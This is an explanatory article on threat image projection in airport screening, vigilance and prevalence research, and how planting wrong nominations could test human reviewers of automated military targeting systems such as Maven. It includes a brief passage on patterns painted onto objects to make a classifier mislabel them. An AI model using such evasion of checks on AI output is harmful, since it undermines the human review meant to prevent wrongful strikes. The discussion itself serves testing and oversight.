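# Threat image projection and injected test targets: measuring how many errors reviewers catch, from airport baggage to military target review

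## How injected tests work in baggage screening and what target review is

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures that airport security officers inspect, and records whether the officers notice them. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that most airports worldwide run such a system. Officers know that it is running, but not which bag will be next.

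Testers could use a similar method in target review, where a person approves or rejects a target that an automated military system has proposed, before anyone uses a weapon. Each proposed target, with its supporting imagery and data, is called a nomination. Testers would insert nominations that they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. An artificial case with a known right answer is called a test item, whether it shows a pistol in a handbag or a farm truck labeled as a missile launcher.

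In both jobs, a person looks through hundreds of ordinary cases to find one that matters. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is meant to catch, and at a checkpoint the prevalence of real bombs is close to zero. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Low prevalence also leaves officers with little feedback. An officer who stops a harmless bag soon finds out because a colleague opens it, but one who lets a knife through usually never learns of the mistake.

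Feedback in target review has different gaps from feedback in baggage screening. When a reviewer rejects a nomination, there may be no reason to find out what the object was. When the reviewer approves it, footage taken after the strike shows whether the weapon hit the chosen location, which is a separate matter from whether that location was a proper target. Wrong nominations are also probably much more common than bombs in luggage, though the rate will depend on the system and the terrain.

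### One test from start to finish

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of cabin-baggage records from a European airport and described its routine. Officers there rotate between four positions at the checkpoint, usually every 20 minutes or so. At the X-ray screen each one logs in under a personal ID, so that every answer belongs to a known person. A single test then runs like this:

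1. The software draws an image from a library. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and 600 or more of the images in each were of improvised bombs. Every object appears in four images from different angles, so 1,000 images stand for roughly 250 objects.
2. The software places the image at a random position in the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag and merges the two. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain, it has to compute a believable colour and brightness from the material and density of everything that overlaps, and to apply the same processing, such as edge enhancement, to both images. Mistakes leave an artifact, a visible flaw that shows the image was composed.
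3. The officer inspects the picture and either presses a button to report a suspected item or lets the bag pass.
4. A message appears. After a button press it shows at once whether a test item was present. If the officer has not reacted to a test item within a set time, the message reports a miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe.
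5. If the officer caught a test item, the software removes it and the officer inspects the same bag again. If the officer pressed the button and there was no test item, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosive.
6. The system stores a hit or a miss under the officer's ID.

The second look in step 5 protects passengers, because the bag is going onto a real aircraft and a projected gun can cover a real knife or draw the screener's attention away from it.

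Test items appeared in 2.9 percent of bags at this airport, so an officer who inspected 200 bags would encounter about six. Missing one is not dangerous, because the projected gun does not exist. In target review, however, an approved test nomination may point to a real place, so something has to stop it before it reaches a weapon.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every yes-or-no judgement of this kind has four possible outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people decide whether a signal is present. In target review the "signal" is an error in the nomination, so a reviewer who rejects a nomination containing an error scores a hit.

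| Outcome | Baggage screening | Target review |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The bag holds a prohibited item and the officer flags it | The nomination is wrong and the reviewer rejects it |
| Miss | The bag holds a prohibited item and the officer passes it | The nomination is wrong and the reviewer approves it |
| False alarm | The bag is harmless and the officer flags it | The nomination is sound and the reviewer rejects it |
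| Correct rejection | The bag is harmless and the officer passes it | The nomination is sound and the reviewer approves it |

The term "correct rejection" is awkward for target review, because the reviewer makes one by approving a sound case and rejecting only the suspicion of an error. The catch rate is the share of wrong cases that the reviewer flags. Screening studies call this the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags.

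### Fictional and combined images

The cabin-baggage routine above uses fictional threat images, which are stored X-rays of a threat alone that the software merges into the picture of a real bag. Systems for hold baggage, the luggage that passengers check in, can instead use combined threat images, which are stored pictures of a whole bag with the threat already inside. The software shows each combined image between two real bags.

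Hofer and Schwaninger explain that cabin checkpoints cannot use combined images because the officer sees the passengers and their luggage. A suitcase that appeared on the screen but not on the belt would reveal the test. In many hold-baggage systems, officers work apart from the passengers and cannot compare the image with the actual bag.

Combined images give testers much more control. They can check every image in advance and discard any that are too easy, too hard or plainly artificial. The difficulty also stays fixed because the same bomb always sits in the same place behind the same clutter, whereas a fictional pistol might appear in a nearly empty handbag one day and behind a laptop the next. For the hold-baggage system in their study, Hofer and Schwaninger used a library built from 64 improvised bombs that police experts had chosen. Each bomb went into eight bags of graded difficulty,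 and each bag also appeared without its bomb, for a total of 1,024 images (64 × 8 × 2).

Only combined images give a true false alarm rate, because the testers know what is in every inserted bag, including the harmless ones. When a cabin officer presses the button and no test item is present, the system logs a "non-TIP alarm", even if the officer has spotted a real knife. The cabin system also keeps no record of the harmless bags that officers correctly pass, so an analyst has to estimate their number from the average rate of tests. Among the 333 cabin officers whom Hofer and Schwaninger studied, non-TIP alarm rates ran from 0 to 19 percent. The spread shows that some officers press the button far more readily than others, but none of these figures is a false alarm rate. Hofer and Schwaninger proposed logging the real finds separately and subtracting them, which would partly fix the problem.

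Both designs have counterparts in target review. Testers could plant one error in a live nomination, such as an outdated photograph or a wrong location, much as the software inserts a pistol into the image of a live bag. They could also assemble a complete nomination in advance. This looks feasible for reviewers who, like hold-baggage officers, work from a screen far from the thing in the picture. Some of the assembled nominations would have to be free of errors, because otherwise testers could not tell a careful reviewer from one who rejects nearly everything.

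### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate depends on both how well a person can tell a threat from a harmless object and how readily that person raises the alarm. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Each picture leaves the officer with some amount of suspicion. Pictures that contain a weapon cause more suspicion on average, but the ranges for pictures with and without weapons overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the officer presses the button. An officer with a low, or liberal, criterion gets more hits and more false alarms than one with a high, or conservative, criterion.

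Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 85 percent becomes 1.04.

Suppose two hypothetical officers screen the same bags. Officer A catches 85 percent of threats and wrongly stops 10 percent of harmless bags, while Officer B catches 93 percent and wrongly stops 20 percent. B has the higher catch rate, but both have a d′ of 2.32 (1.04 − (−1.28) for A and 1.48 − (−0.84) for B). By this measure, they are equally good at telling threats from harmless bags. B is just more willing to stop a bag, which leads to 100 more needless searches for every 1,000 harmless bags.

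d′ is a flawed measure for this kind of work because it can change when officers change only how readily they flag a bag. Sterchi and colleagues analysed a simulated screening task in which 31 professional officers judged 128 bag images, half of them with a prohibited item. When the officers followed an instruction to decide more liberally, their d′ fell, although their eyesight and training had not changed. The likely cause is that threats vary widely in difficulty, so the suspicion they arouse varies more than the suspicion harmless bags arouse. Loosening the criterion then adds fewer hits than the formula for d′ implies. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, Sterchi and colleagues estimated that z(catch rate) rises only half as much as z(false alarm rate).

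That changes the comparison of the two imaginary officers. If A stopped 20 percent of harmless bags, A's catch rate would rise to about 90 percent. B catches 93 percent at the same false alarm rate, so B is slightly better at spotting threats. Sterchi and colleagues recommend that analysts always compute a corrected measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which includes this factor of one half, alongside d′. The factor comes from airport officers looking at bags and might differ for reviewers of drone footage, but analysts need both the catch rate and the false alarm rate in any setting.

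### From radar scopes to checkpoints

The idea of mixing false signals with real ones is older than airport screening. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, searching for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

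Later experiments relevant to injection found that observers detect signals more accurately when sessions contain more of them, and that practising with frequent signals improves later performance even if signals become rare. They also found that much of the decline in detection over a watch occurs because observers adopt a more conservative criterion for reporting a signal, while their sensitivity stays largely intact except in very demanding tasks.

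In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. The US Army had already tried a version of this. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments at Fort Bliss with about 600 National Guard trainees, who watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up in turn and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed. In one experiment some trainees also saw or heard false signals, at 6 or 12 an hour. Extra signals were not among the three most effective measures, which were supervision, spaced rest breaks and working in pairs whose members could consult each other. The experiment was a weak trial of what airports do now, because the false signals looked or sounded different from the real ones. They added stimulation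 to a dull task but did not test whether trainees could detect a real signal.

In 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration was introducing TIP at US checkpoints. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that officials hoped to make officers more diligent by showing them fictional threats throughout a shift and recording their responses. *Covert Testing*, a page from about 2012 by the TSA, the agency that runs US airport screening, reported tens of thousands of TIP images.

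Long before that, airports used covert tests, in which a person or team presents a real object to the working system without telling the reviewers. The TSA dates the practice to the 1970s, when testers carried fully assembled mock bombs and guns, and says that later testers used items as small as a pen cap. A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including the machine, the procedures and the hand search, while TIP tests only what an officer does with a picture. Covert tests are also slow and take a lot of staff time. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied supplied fewer than 1,200 covert test results, compared with about 1.2 million TIP events.

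### What a target reviewer does

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, is the best-documented example of automated target nomination. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data company. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives enough detail to follow one target through the system.

The version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video for possible targets and mark each detection on the user's screen with a yellow box. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that after Maven gained a large language model in late 2024, commanders could also generate target lists by category, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by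 strategic importance.

Analysts then review the labels the software has attached and confirm or correct them. To act on a detection, a user selects it, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. In March 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

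A wrong nomination can therefore go through two human judgements, one on whether the label is right and one on whether to strike. Target review here covers both. The person who decides on the strike might still catch an error the analyst missed, if they look at the evidence again instead of just trusting the analyst's check.

How long either person has to decide is hard to determine, but the volume is large. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes the exercises through which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, cites that work for the ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. CSIS puts the corps's targeting cell at roughly 20 people, who would each have 72 seconds per decision if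 they shared 1,000 decisions equally. The hourly figure is a goal, not a measured pace, and many tactical decisions are not target approvals. An officer screening cabin bags decides within seconds, so the pace of the two jobs may differ less than their stakes suggest.

The closest airport parallel to target review is hold baggage screening, where a person also checks what a machine has flagged. CASRA (2026), a Zurich research centre, explains that automated explosives detection flags suspicious areas and officers then inspect the bags that set off the alarm. In the experiment it describes, 51 professional hold-baggage officers made better decisions about these bags with 3D images than with 2D images of equal quality. So the quality of a human check on a machine depends partly on what the person is shown, which in target review means the imagery and data attached to the nomination.

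Baggage screening and target review differ in which mistake is more serious. A hold-baggage officer's worst error is to dismiss a correct alarm, while a target reviewer's worst error, at least for the people on the ground, is to accept a wrong nomination. That is closer to confirming an alarm on a harmless suitcase, which an airport counts as a false alarm and settles with a further search. The harmless bags in a combined-image library are therefore a better model for a wrong nomination than the bags with bombs in them, because officers' responses to them show how often people see a threat that is not there. Hofer and Schwaninger found that this rate, too, varied substantially between hold-baggage officers.

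## Whether injecting targets makes reviewers catch more

Planting errors lets testers measure how many a reviewer catches. Many testers also hope that it will improve reviewers' performance, as US officials did when they brought TIP to checkpoints, because a reviewer who meets errors more often may look harder for them. A rising catch rate on test items doesn't prove that planting errors helps, since reviewers may just be getting used to the test items. Proof would require reviewers to find more of the targets that nobody planted, or that the experimenters treated as real. Only a few experiments have measured this, using baggage images, sonar displays, mammograms and laboratory tasks. None of them involved military target nominations.

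### How much rarity costs

The argument for injection starts from the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In 2005 the vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures that looked a little like X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They could study each picture for as long as they liked.

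The US Navy had paid for a similar experiment decades earlier. Young (1968), in *The Effect of Signal Incidence on Detectability*, showed 16 young men film strips of a simulated sonar display and hid 30 signals at each of four rates. At the lowest rate, 0.1 percent, that took 30,000 frames, and the men sometimes went up to a week without a signal. Young trained them to raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of frames, and the only feedback they received was whether they were keeping to that figure.

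The men detected 82 percent of the signals when signals appeared in 10 percent of frames and 48 percent when they appeared in 0.1 percent. Their false alarm rate stayed near 1 percent throughout, so a more conservative criterion alone cannot explain the misses, and the men must have become worse at telling a signal from noise.

The closest hospital equivalent to TIP is an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), reported in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the routine work of 14 breast radiologists. Each case had a fictitious name and a suitable medical history and went to one radiologist, who learned it was planted only when trying to file a final abnormal report. No radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of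 the 14 read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found seven in the session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Percentage of targets missed, by how often targets appeared:

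| Experiment | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, simulated bags | 7 | 16 | – | 30 | – |
| Young, stronger sonar signal | – | 18 | 33 | 47 | 52 |
| Young, weaker sonar signal | – | 49 | 65 | 75 | – |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12 | – | – | 30 | – |

The mammogram comparison is less well controlled than the others because the clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than prevalence. A better design was not feasible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their clinic patients had cancer, and they could not read the thousands of normal mammograms needed to bring the laboratory rate down to 1 percent. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patient is real. That is reasonable, but interruptions and fatigue, which may both be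 more common in a working clinic than in a three-hour study, could still contribute.

Another radiology group, led by David Gur, found in a 2003 laboratory study that prevalence did not change how well readers separated diseased images from healthy ones overall. When the group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had varied with prevalence, as they would if readers had changed their criterion. So researchers agree that people are more reluctant to report rare targets, but disagree about whether they are also less able to see them.

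Injecting targets at the rate used in the hospital study did not solve the problem. The planted cancers raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and the radiologists still missed 30 percent of them. The European airport described earlier put test items in 2.9 percent of bags, which is only a little higher. Linear interpolation between Young's sonar results at 1 and 5 percent gives a detection rate of about 60 percent at that prevalence, compared with 48 percent at 0.1 percent. If baggage screening followed the same pattern as sonar, the extra targets would recover some of the lost detections, but most of the loss would remain.

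The rarity of each type of target also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared. A library covering many kinds of error in target review would show each kind far less often than the overall test rate suggests.

### Hasty answers or misjudgements

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. They suspected that after hundreds of empty displays, people press "no" out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. If so, an undo button would be a much simpler remedy than injection.

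Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, volunteers missed 10 percent of tools when 50 percent of displays contained one, 19 percent when 10 percent did, and 31 percent when 2 percent did. With the key, they missed 4, 10 and 10 percent, and the rise was not statistically significant. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses.

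The response times also support this. Volunteers who had no key slowed down by about a sixth of a second just after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them they had missed it, so at least some of them must have noticed.

Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tested the idea on simulated baggage, a harder search, in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). Searchers still missed more targets when targets were rare, whether they could correct their answers or had to confirm each one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) reconcile the two results by attributing the extra misses to haste in easy searches with few objects and to something else in difficult ones.

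Fleck and Mitroff were cautious about how widely their result applied. Their volunteers took less than 3 seconds per display. Radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so a slip of the finger is an unlikely reason for a missed tumour. Airport officers spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, which is much closer to the volunteers' pace.

Deciding whether a blurred vehicle is a missile launcher is more like reading a mammogram than spotting a hammer among birds. Reviewers working through a long queue could still make slips, and a confirmation step or a short period for withdrawing an approval would catch some of them. One of these is worth adding before testers inject any targets, because otherwise the catch rate will mix slips with misjudgements and testers won't know which kind of error training needs to address.

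### Planting extra targets

In 2007, Wolfe and five colleagues tried seven ways to stop searchers from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists all seven, including pairing searchers, forcing slower responses and adding targets of a more common kind. Pairing did not help much because when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

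According to Chen and Howe's summary, people who were looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of pictures did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. Planting one type of target may therefore leave people no better at finding another, which matters for anyone planning a test library.

Bursts of frequent targets worked best of the remedies. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2 percent of the bags held a target. The experimenters interspersed ten bursts of 40 bags in which half held a target and volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right. The volunteers then missed no more targets in the low-prevalence bags than in the bursts. They caught more targets outside the injected set, but they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the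 same, because the bursts had made them readier to say yes. The bursts also added 400 bags to a workload of 1,000.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, published in 2013 by Wolfe and three other colleagues, reports a test of a burst on 125 US officers who had just finished training. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks and the fifth, at most 5 percent of the bags held a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth block, the burst, half of the bags held a threat and the officers got full feedback. Officers caught more threats in the fifth block than in the first three, and this time, as Chen and Howe note, d′ rose as well as the willingness to raise an alarm. The blocks came in a fixed order, so practice may account for part of the gain. In a 2011 experiment, cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical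 cancer, responded similarly to a burst.

The effect of bursts had worn off within a few dozen trials in earlier experiments, so Chen and Howe wanted a steadier method. Their design is the closest test of continuous injection. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked what would happen if only one person read each image and used the time saved to read fake images that always contained a target.

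Chen and Howe ran this experiment twice with students, first on displays of letters and then on faint blurred discs that imitated tumours. Adding fakes raised the share of displays with a target from 4 to 44 percent, so about five in every twelve displays were fake. The students knew there would be fakes and got feedback only on them. Chen and Howe calculated hits and false alarms from the real displays alone, as a test of injection requires.

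Students who were shown fakes caught more real targets in both experiments. With the letters, there was weak evidence that they also became better at telling targets from distractors. With the imitation tumours, their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20 percent, and their sensitivity was no better than that of the students who read in pairs. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

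That verdict is based on comparing one reader plus fakes with two readers. It leaves open whether fakes would help a reader who already works alone, as most airport officers do. It is still a useful warning for target review, because an organisation with reviewers' time to spare could use it for a second reviewer instead of fakes.

### Sonar operators and inspectors

Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) provide the closest military evidence in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*. Sonar operators search for weak or brief signals, go for long periods without any, and usually never learn whether they missed one. In a 2007 Canadian defence review, *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, Arrabito, Abel and Lam put the gap between targets at days or weeks. Mackie and colleagues injected artificial signals into the display, told operators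 how they were performing, and measured how long operators took to detect a target.

In each of four experiments, operators detected targets markedly faster with injection and feedback than without. The advantage generally grew as the watch went on and attention faded. Mackie and colleagues found that the higher number of signals could not explain the whole benefit. With injection and feedback, operators also set a lower threshold for reporting a target and spent significantly more time looking at the search display. Their detection efficiency rose too, so the lower threshold did not account for all of the improvement.

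False alarms increased modestly, but Mackie and colleagues judged this tolerable because the operators detected targets so much sooner. The operators quickly recognised most of the false alarms and reported them as such. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators using prototype displays of an advanced system. The use of trained operators matters because so much of this research relies on students.

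False reports are easier to correct in sonar than in target review. A sonar operator who reports a false contact can keep watching it and withdraw the report, while a reviewer's decision on a nomination may be the last chance to look. The experiments also used simulated watches. Arrabito and colleagues, who listed signal injection among their remedies for sonar, noted that researchers had explored all of these remedies only in controlled laboratory experiments.

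An older study by R. T. Wilkinson, published in 1964, took injection apart more carefully. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes it. Wilkinson's listeners sat through an hour of tones against background noise every day for five days, and had to tell tones of half a second from tones of 0.37 seconds. Everyone did three sessions without artificial signals and two sessions under one of four treatments:

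- 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones, with full knowledge of results
- the same 40 signals, with partial knowledge of results
- the same 40 signals, with no knowledge of results
- 40 artificial signals of a different length, with full knowledge of results

Listeners detected more real signals when Wilkinson added artificial ones, even when these differed from the real ones. Detection was better with knowledge of results than without. Listeners with artificial signals also gave more false alarms, and Reece reports the conclusion that their criterion for reporting a signal had become less conservative.

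Reece followed this up with her own visual task. In one condition, she made real signals more frequent as the session went on. In another, she kept the rate of real signals steady and made artificial ones more frequent. Both changes kept the criterion stable and removed the decline in performance over the session. Artificial signals worked as well as real ones, at least in their effect on people's willingness to report a signal.

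Artificial signals do not always help. Reece also describes a 1968 experiment by Baker and O'Hanlon, who let some observers see a reference copy of the display, with or without signals in it, during a 90-minute watch. Observers who had just seen the copy with signals were more likely to catch the next real signal, but average performance did not differ significantly between the four groups. In some groups the extra signals came only about once every half hour, which may have been too infrequent.

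### Which part of injection does the work

Injecting targets changes at least four things at once. Reviewers see more targets, learn how they are doing, report targets more readily and may look for longer.

Adding targets can help reviewers catch more even without feedback. Wilkinson's listeners improved without being told their results, and Young's observers found more signals when signals were more frequent, without being told which ones they had caught. Mackie and colleagues' result shows that signal rate does not explain all of the benefit.

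Feedback adds to the effect, and in some settings the effect depends on it. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people, from complete novices to doctors, used an app to judge whether pictures of skin lesions showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, either half or a fifth of them melanomas, and some blocks gave feedback after every answer.

After a block with feedback, people were readier to say "melanoma" in the next block if melanomas had been common, and less ready if they had been rare. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next block, whatever their prevalence. d′ hardly changed. The shift was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the delay between blocks made no significant difference. The shift therefore lasted longer than the few dozen trials reported in the work that Chen and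 Howe cite, and nobody has yet explained the discrepancy.

Feedback may determine whether rare targets cause more misses. In a 2018 study, people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rarer, which is the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested for both patterns by having people search for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who got feedback after every answer missed more Ts when only 20 percent of displays held one than when 80 percent did. The 98 people who got no feedback did not reliably miss more Ts when they were rare, but did give more false alarms.

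Fleck and Mitroff's results seem to contradict this, because their volunteers had no feedback and still missed targets more often when they were rare. But an on-screen notice told the volunteers how common targets would be before every 200 displays. The simplest explanation for both results is that people become conservative when they know targets are rare, and feedback is one way they find out. Cox similarly suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and lower their standard to compensate.

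This creates a risk for target review. Reviewers now get little feedback on real nominations, so they may not know how rare errors are. A programme that injects a few wrong nominations and reports every result could teach them that errors are rare and make them approve more. In the melanoma experiment, a block with 20 percent melanomas and feedback shifted responses in that direction. The effect could be weaker in airports, where systems send a message only after an alarm or a missed test item, so screeners get no feedback when they correctly clear a harmless bag. Testers could check for the effect by comparing how often reviewers reject real nominations before and after the programme starts.

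The content of the feedback may also matter. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, had 119 students watch pairs of digits for half an hour and press a key when the two digits were equal or differed by one. Some students saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" and their response time. Others saw a smiling or angry face, a neutral acknowledgement or nothing. Only the students who saw their results in words and numbers responded faster than those who saw nothing, and no group was more accurate than another. The task was probably too easy to show much, since the students got better as the session went on. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that showing reviewers a message is enough to improve their judgement.

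Longer looking alone is the least convincing explanation. Operators in the sonar experiments did look longer, and Chen and Howe's students spent 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 before deciding that a letter display held no target. But volunteers whom Wolfe and colleagues penalised for fast answers in 2007 slowed down and still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that having to monitor their time gave these volunteers a second task, so the results may understate the benefit of looking longer. Even so, Chen and Howe's students caught more imitation tumours when fakes were added, without spending longer on the displays they judged clear.

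Injection shifted the criterion in nearly every experiment, making people readier to report a target. It is much less certain whether injection also makes them better at recognising one. Mackie and colleagues and the 2013 airport study found some gain, while the 2007 bursts, the imitation tumours and the melanoma pictures produced little or none.

### What a readier reviewer costs

A change of criterion is still worthwhile if misses do enough harm. In target review, a "yes" means rejecting the nomination, so injection would make reviewers reject more nominations, including sound ones. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, and catches 70 percent of the wrong ones while rejecting 5 percent of the sound ones. Injection then makes the reviewer more willing to reject, and the share of sound nominations rejected rises to 15 percent.

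If z(catch rate) rises half as fast as z(false alarm rate), as Sterchi and colleagues estimated for airport officers, the catch rate rises to about 80 percent. The reviewer then stops five more wrong nominations (40 instead of 35) but also rejects about 95 more sound ones (142 instead of 47).

Many people would accept that trade, since each wrong approval can kill someone who should not have been a target. It is easier to accept if a second analyst can review a rejected nomination and return it within minutes, and harder if the target is a launcher that will have moved by then. Commanders who see good targets rejected may also push reviewers to approve faster, which would undo the shift. The numbers in a real system will differ, but testers should expect a similar trade and decide beforehand how many extra rejections they will accept.

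Organisations can also try to help reviewers catch more errors without injecting anything into live work. A reviewer could start a shift with a short block of practice nominations, half of them wrong, and see the right answer after each one, as the newly trained airport officers did before their last block. This would keep the false nominations out of live targeting. Researchers have not shown that the effect lasts a whole shift, because the melanoma blocks were only 80 pictures long and the effect in earlier laboratory studies faded sooner than that. A practice block also doesn't measure how reviewers behave when they think the nominations are real, so an organisation that wants to measure this still has to inject false nominations into live work.

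## Choosing which errors to inject into target review

Testers who inject wrong nominations must choose what is wrong with them. This choice is easy at airports, where a test bag contains a gun, a knife or a bomb. A wrong nomination may have nothing odd in its picture. The photograph can be a sharp image of a real building at the right coordinates, with a label that reads "barracks" when the building is a school.

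A baggage officer searches an image for something hidden, while a target reviewer mostly checks a claim that a machine has already made, usually a box around an object, a label and some supporting records. Officers typically fail by overlooking something, whereas reviewers typically fail by accepting a wrong claim.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Approving a bad nomination is an error of commission, and overlooking a missile launcher because the software put no box around it is an error of omission.

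People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, known as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. If a test set contained no sound nominations, reviewers could score well by rejecting everything.

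### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | What testers change | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian object labelled military | A truck with an air compressor, labelled as a missile launcher | The label on a real picture | The truck is too short |
| Physical decoy | An inflatable launcher in a field | The picture, plus a second picture from another sensor or another day | A cold engine, no wheel tracks |
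| Image altered to fool the software | A bus with a pattern on its roof, labelled as a launcher with high confidence | The picture or its label, and the confidence shown | It is plainly a bus |
| Outdated record | A school that a database still lists as a naval building | The supporting data | A newer photograph, the school's website |
| Missed target | A real launcher by a tree line, with no box around it | The box, which testers delete | The launcher itself |

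The compressor truck is a real example. In 1995 the US Air Force made radar images of a Soviet-built Scud missile launcher at a base in Florida, and parked the truck nearby because it resembled the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) gives the lengths as about 43 feet for the launcher and 30 for the truck. At roughly 4 feet per pixel, the launcher is about eleven pixels long and the truck about seven. Both can look like bright smudges, which a reviewer can tell apart by measuring but probably not at a glance.

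For the reviewer, altered images are close to the mislabelled truck. An enemy might paint a pattern that makes the classifier, the software that assigns labels, label a bus as a "launcher", but a person looking at the picture still sees a bus. Testers can therefore stage this error by attaching a wrong label with high confidence to an ordinary picture. They need a pattern that fools the software only if they want to know whether reviewers recognise such patterns.

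Decoys are harder to test fairly. A good inflatable launcher looks real from above, so even a careful reviewer can't identify it from one photograph. Testers would have to supply more evidence, such as an infrared image showing a cold engine or images from several days showing that the object never moves.

To inject an outdated record, testers have to change the supporting data but can leave the image unchanged. The easiest way may be to find a building whose record someone has since corrected and show reviewers the old version. Testers then have to make the rest of the file match the old record, except for the clues they leave in on purpose, and keep the false version out of the databases that everyone else uses.

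A missed target differs from the other errors because there is no nomination to reject. Testers could take footage in which the software marked a launcher correctly, delete the box and see whether the reviewer reports the vehicle. The reviewer then has to search the imagery, so this test is the closest of the five to what airports do. It suits only reviewers whose job includes watching the surrounding imagery, because someone who sees only a queue of nominations cannot find the vehicle.

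### Twenty seconds or five hours

Few public accounts describe how people review machine-made nominations, and the best known is disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported for +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), a source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just long enough to make sure the target was male.

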